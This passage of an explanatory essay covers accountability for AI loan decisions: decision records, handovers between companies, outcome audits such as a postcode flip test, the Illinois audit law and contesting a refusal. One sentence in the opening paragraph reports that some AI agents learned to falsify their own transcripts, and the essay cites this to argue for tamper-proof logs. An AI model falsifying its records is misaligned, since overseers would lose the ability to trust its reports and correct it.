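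To rerun a loan decision, an outsider also needs the model version, its system prompt, any settings that control randomness, and a record of any changes staff made afterwards. Kroll and colleagues point out that some systems update themselves after every decision, so the rule may have changed by the time anyone examines it. The bank would have to save the version that made the decision. It should also store these records where the system can't alter them, since some of OpenAI's agents learned to falsify their own transcripts.

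The EU AI Act will require some of this. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically. The Omnibus postponed this requirement, so it will apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027.

Even if each company keeps complete records of its own AI system, those records may not explain an error that arises between two companies. The Observer article describes a hypothetical case in which one company's AI agent helps with a diagnosis, another's writes the prescription and a third's dispenses the drug. When the patient receives the wrong medicine, each company has a log showing that its own system worked properly, but none has a record of what passed from one system to the next.

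The outdated balance could arise in the same way. Suppose a data firm sends the bank "$4,000, as of March", and the bank's software keeps the amount but drops the date. The firm's log shows that it sent a correct figure, and the bank's log shows that the model correctly used the figure it had. To find the mistake, an investigator has to compare the message the firm sent with the version the bank stored. Both companies would have to keep copies labeled with the same reference number.

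Sharing a reference number is technically easy, but the Observer article argues that companies have little incentive to agree on a standard, because a record of the handover would also show who was at fault. It predicts that pressure will come from the businesses that carry the liability, much as insurers and buyers made airlines keep maintenance records. It also recommends that each system have one named person with the authority to change it or shut it down. That gives a forum someone to question, though that person can answer only for what happened inside their own company.

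### Testing what the system does

An auditor can find discrimination without seeing the model or reading an explanation. Kroll and colleagues describe a 1991 study by the legal scholar Ian Ayres, in which testers negotiated for new cars. Women and members of minorities received worse prices than white men even when they used the same strategy. In 2015, Datta and others tested online advertising in a similar way and found that changing a user's gender changed which advertisements for high-paying jobs appeared. They couldn't identify the mechanism or tell whether the result would hold beyond their data.

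Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 applications to the bank's language model twice, changing only the postcode, once to a richer area's and once to a poorer area's. Suppose also that 940 applications get the same answer both times, 50 succeed only with the richer postcode, and ten succeed only with the poorer one. A language model's answers vary somewhat by chance, but if postcodes didn't matter, the 60 changes should split roughly evenly. A split of 50 to ten is very strong evidence that postcodes matter, even if the bank cites savings in its letters.

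Kroll and colleagues consider this kind of test the weakest way to examine software, because an auditor who can see a system's design can test its parts separately and look for the cause. An outside test also covers only the factors someone thought to change. Its great advantage is that the company can't influence the result by choosing how to explain itself.

Illinois recently passed a law requiring a different kind of audit. The law, SB 315, makes it the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement covers companies that train the most powerful models and have annual revenues above $500 million. The annual audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later.

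Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the bill read before final passage, neither the developer nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

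This would have given outsiders a firmer position than the investigators had at OpenAI, where the company had to agree to give them access. But the Illinois auditors will check whether a developer follows its own published plan for catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. They won't check whether a loan applicant was treated fairly. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so members of the public can't sue under it.

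### Why a refused applicant still needs a reason

Audits judge patterns well but individual cases poorly. Suppose one of the 50 applicants who succeeded only with the richer postcode asks whether her address is the reason she didn't get the loan. Ten other applications succeeded only with the poorer postcode, presumably by chance, so chance probably explains about ten of the 50 as well. To learn whether hers is one of them, somebody would have to run her application many times with each postcode.

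An audit may also miss the applicant whose balance was out of date. If the bank has the wrong figure for only a few customers, refusing them barely affects its statistics. But if the bank tells her in its letter that her balance of $4,000 was too low, she can see at once that the figure is wrong.

Leonelli argues that post-hoc explanations can't support a real challenge, because the applicant would be disputing an approximation of the model instead of the model itself. That is true if the applicant wants to challenge the rule, but an applicant who only wants to correct a fact just needs the explanation to point her to the wrong figure.

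Her challenge then shouldn't depend on whether the explanation was faithful. The bank can rerun the application with the balance corrected and everything else unchanged. If the application is now approved, she should get the loan. If it is still rejected, the bank's reason was false or incomplete, and the bank should give her another. This is VERDICT's flip test applied to one person, and it works even if a language model wrote the rationale after the decision. The bank needs a good record of the original application, and a regulator or ombudsman must be able to repeat the test, since the bank has an interest in the result.

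Answering complaints honestly may not deter bad conduct, because a bank can still profit from an unfair rule if few people complain. The bank has more reason to change the rule if an auditor is likely to discover the pattern of unfair decisions and a regulator can then penalize the bank. The table lists the best evidence for each purpose.

| Purpose | Question to answer | Most useful evidence | What an explanation can add |
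|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | What change will stop the fault? | Records of inputs and actions, and reruns with one thing changed | A first guess at the cause |
| Contestation | Is this decision about this person wrong? | The person's data, the rule if it is readable, and a rerun with the disputed fact corrected | Something specific to dispute |
| Compensation | Who must pay for the harm? | Records of actions and handovers, and evidence of the company's tests, warnings and safeguards | Proof of a warning, if staff read it before the harm |
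| Deterrence | Will the company be caught if it behaves badly? | Audits of outcomes, proofs of procedure, and a regulator that can impose penalties | A lead for the auditor to test |
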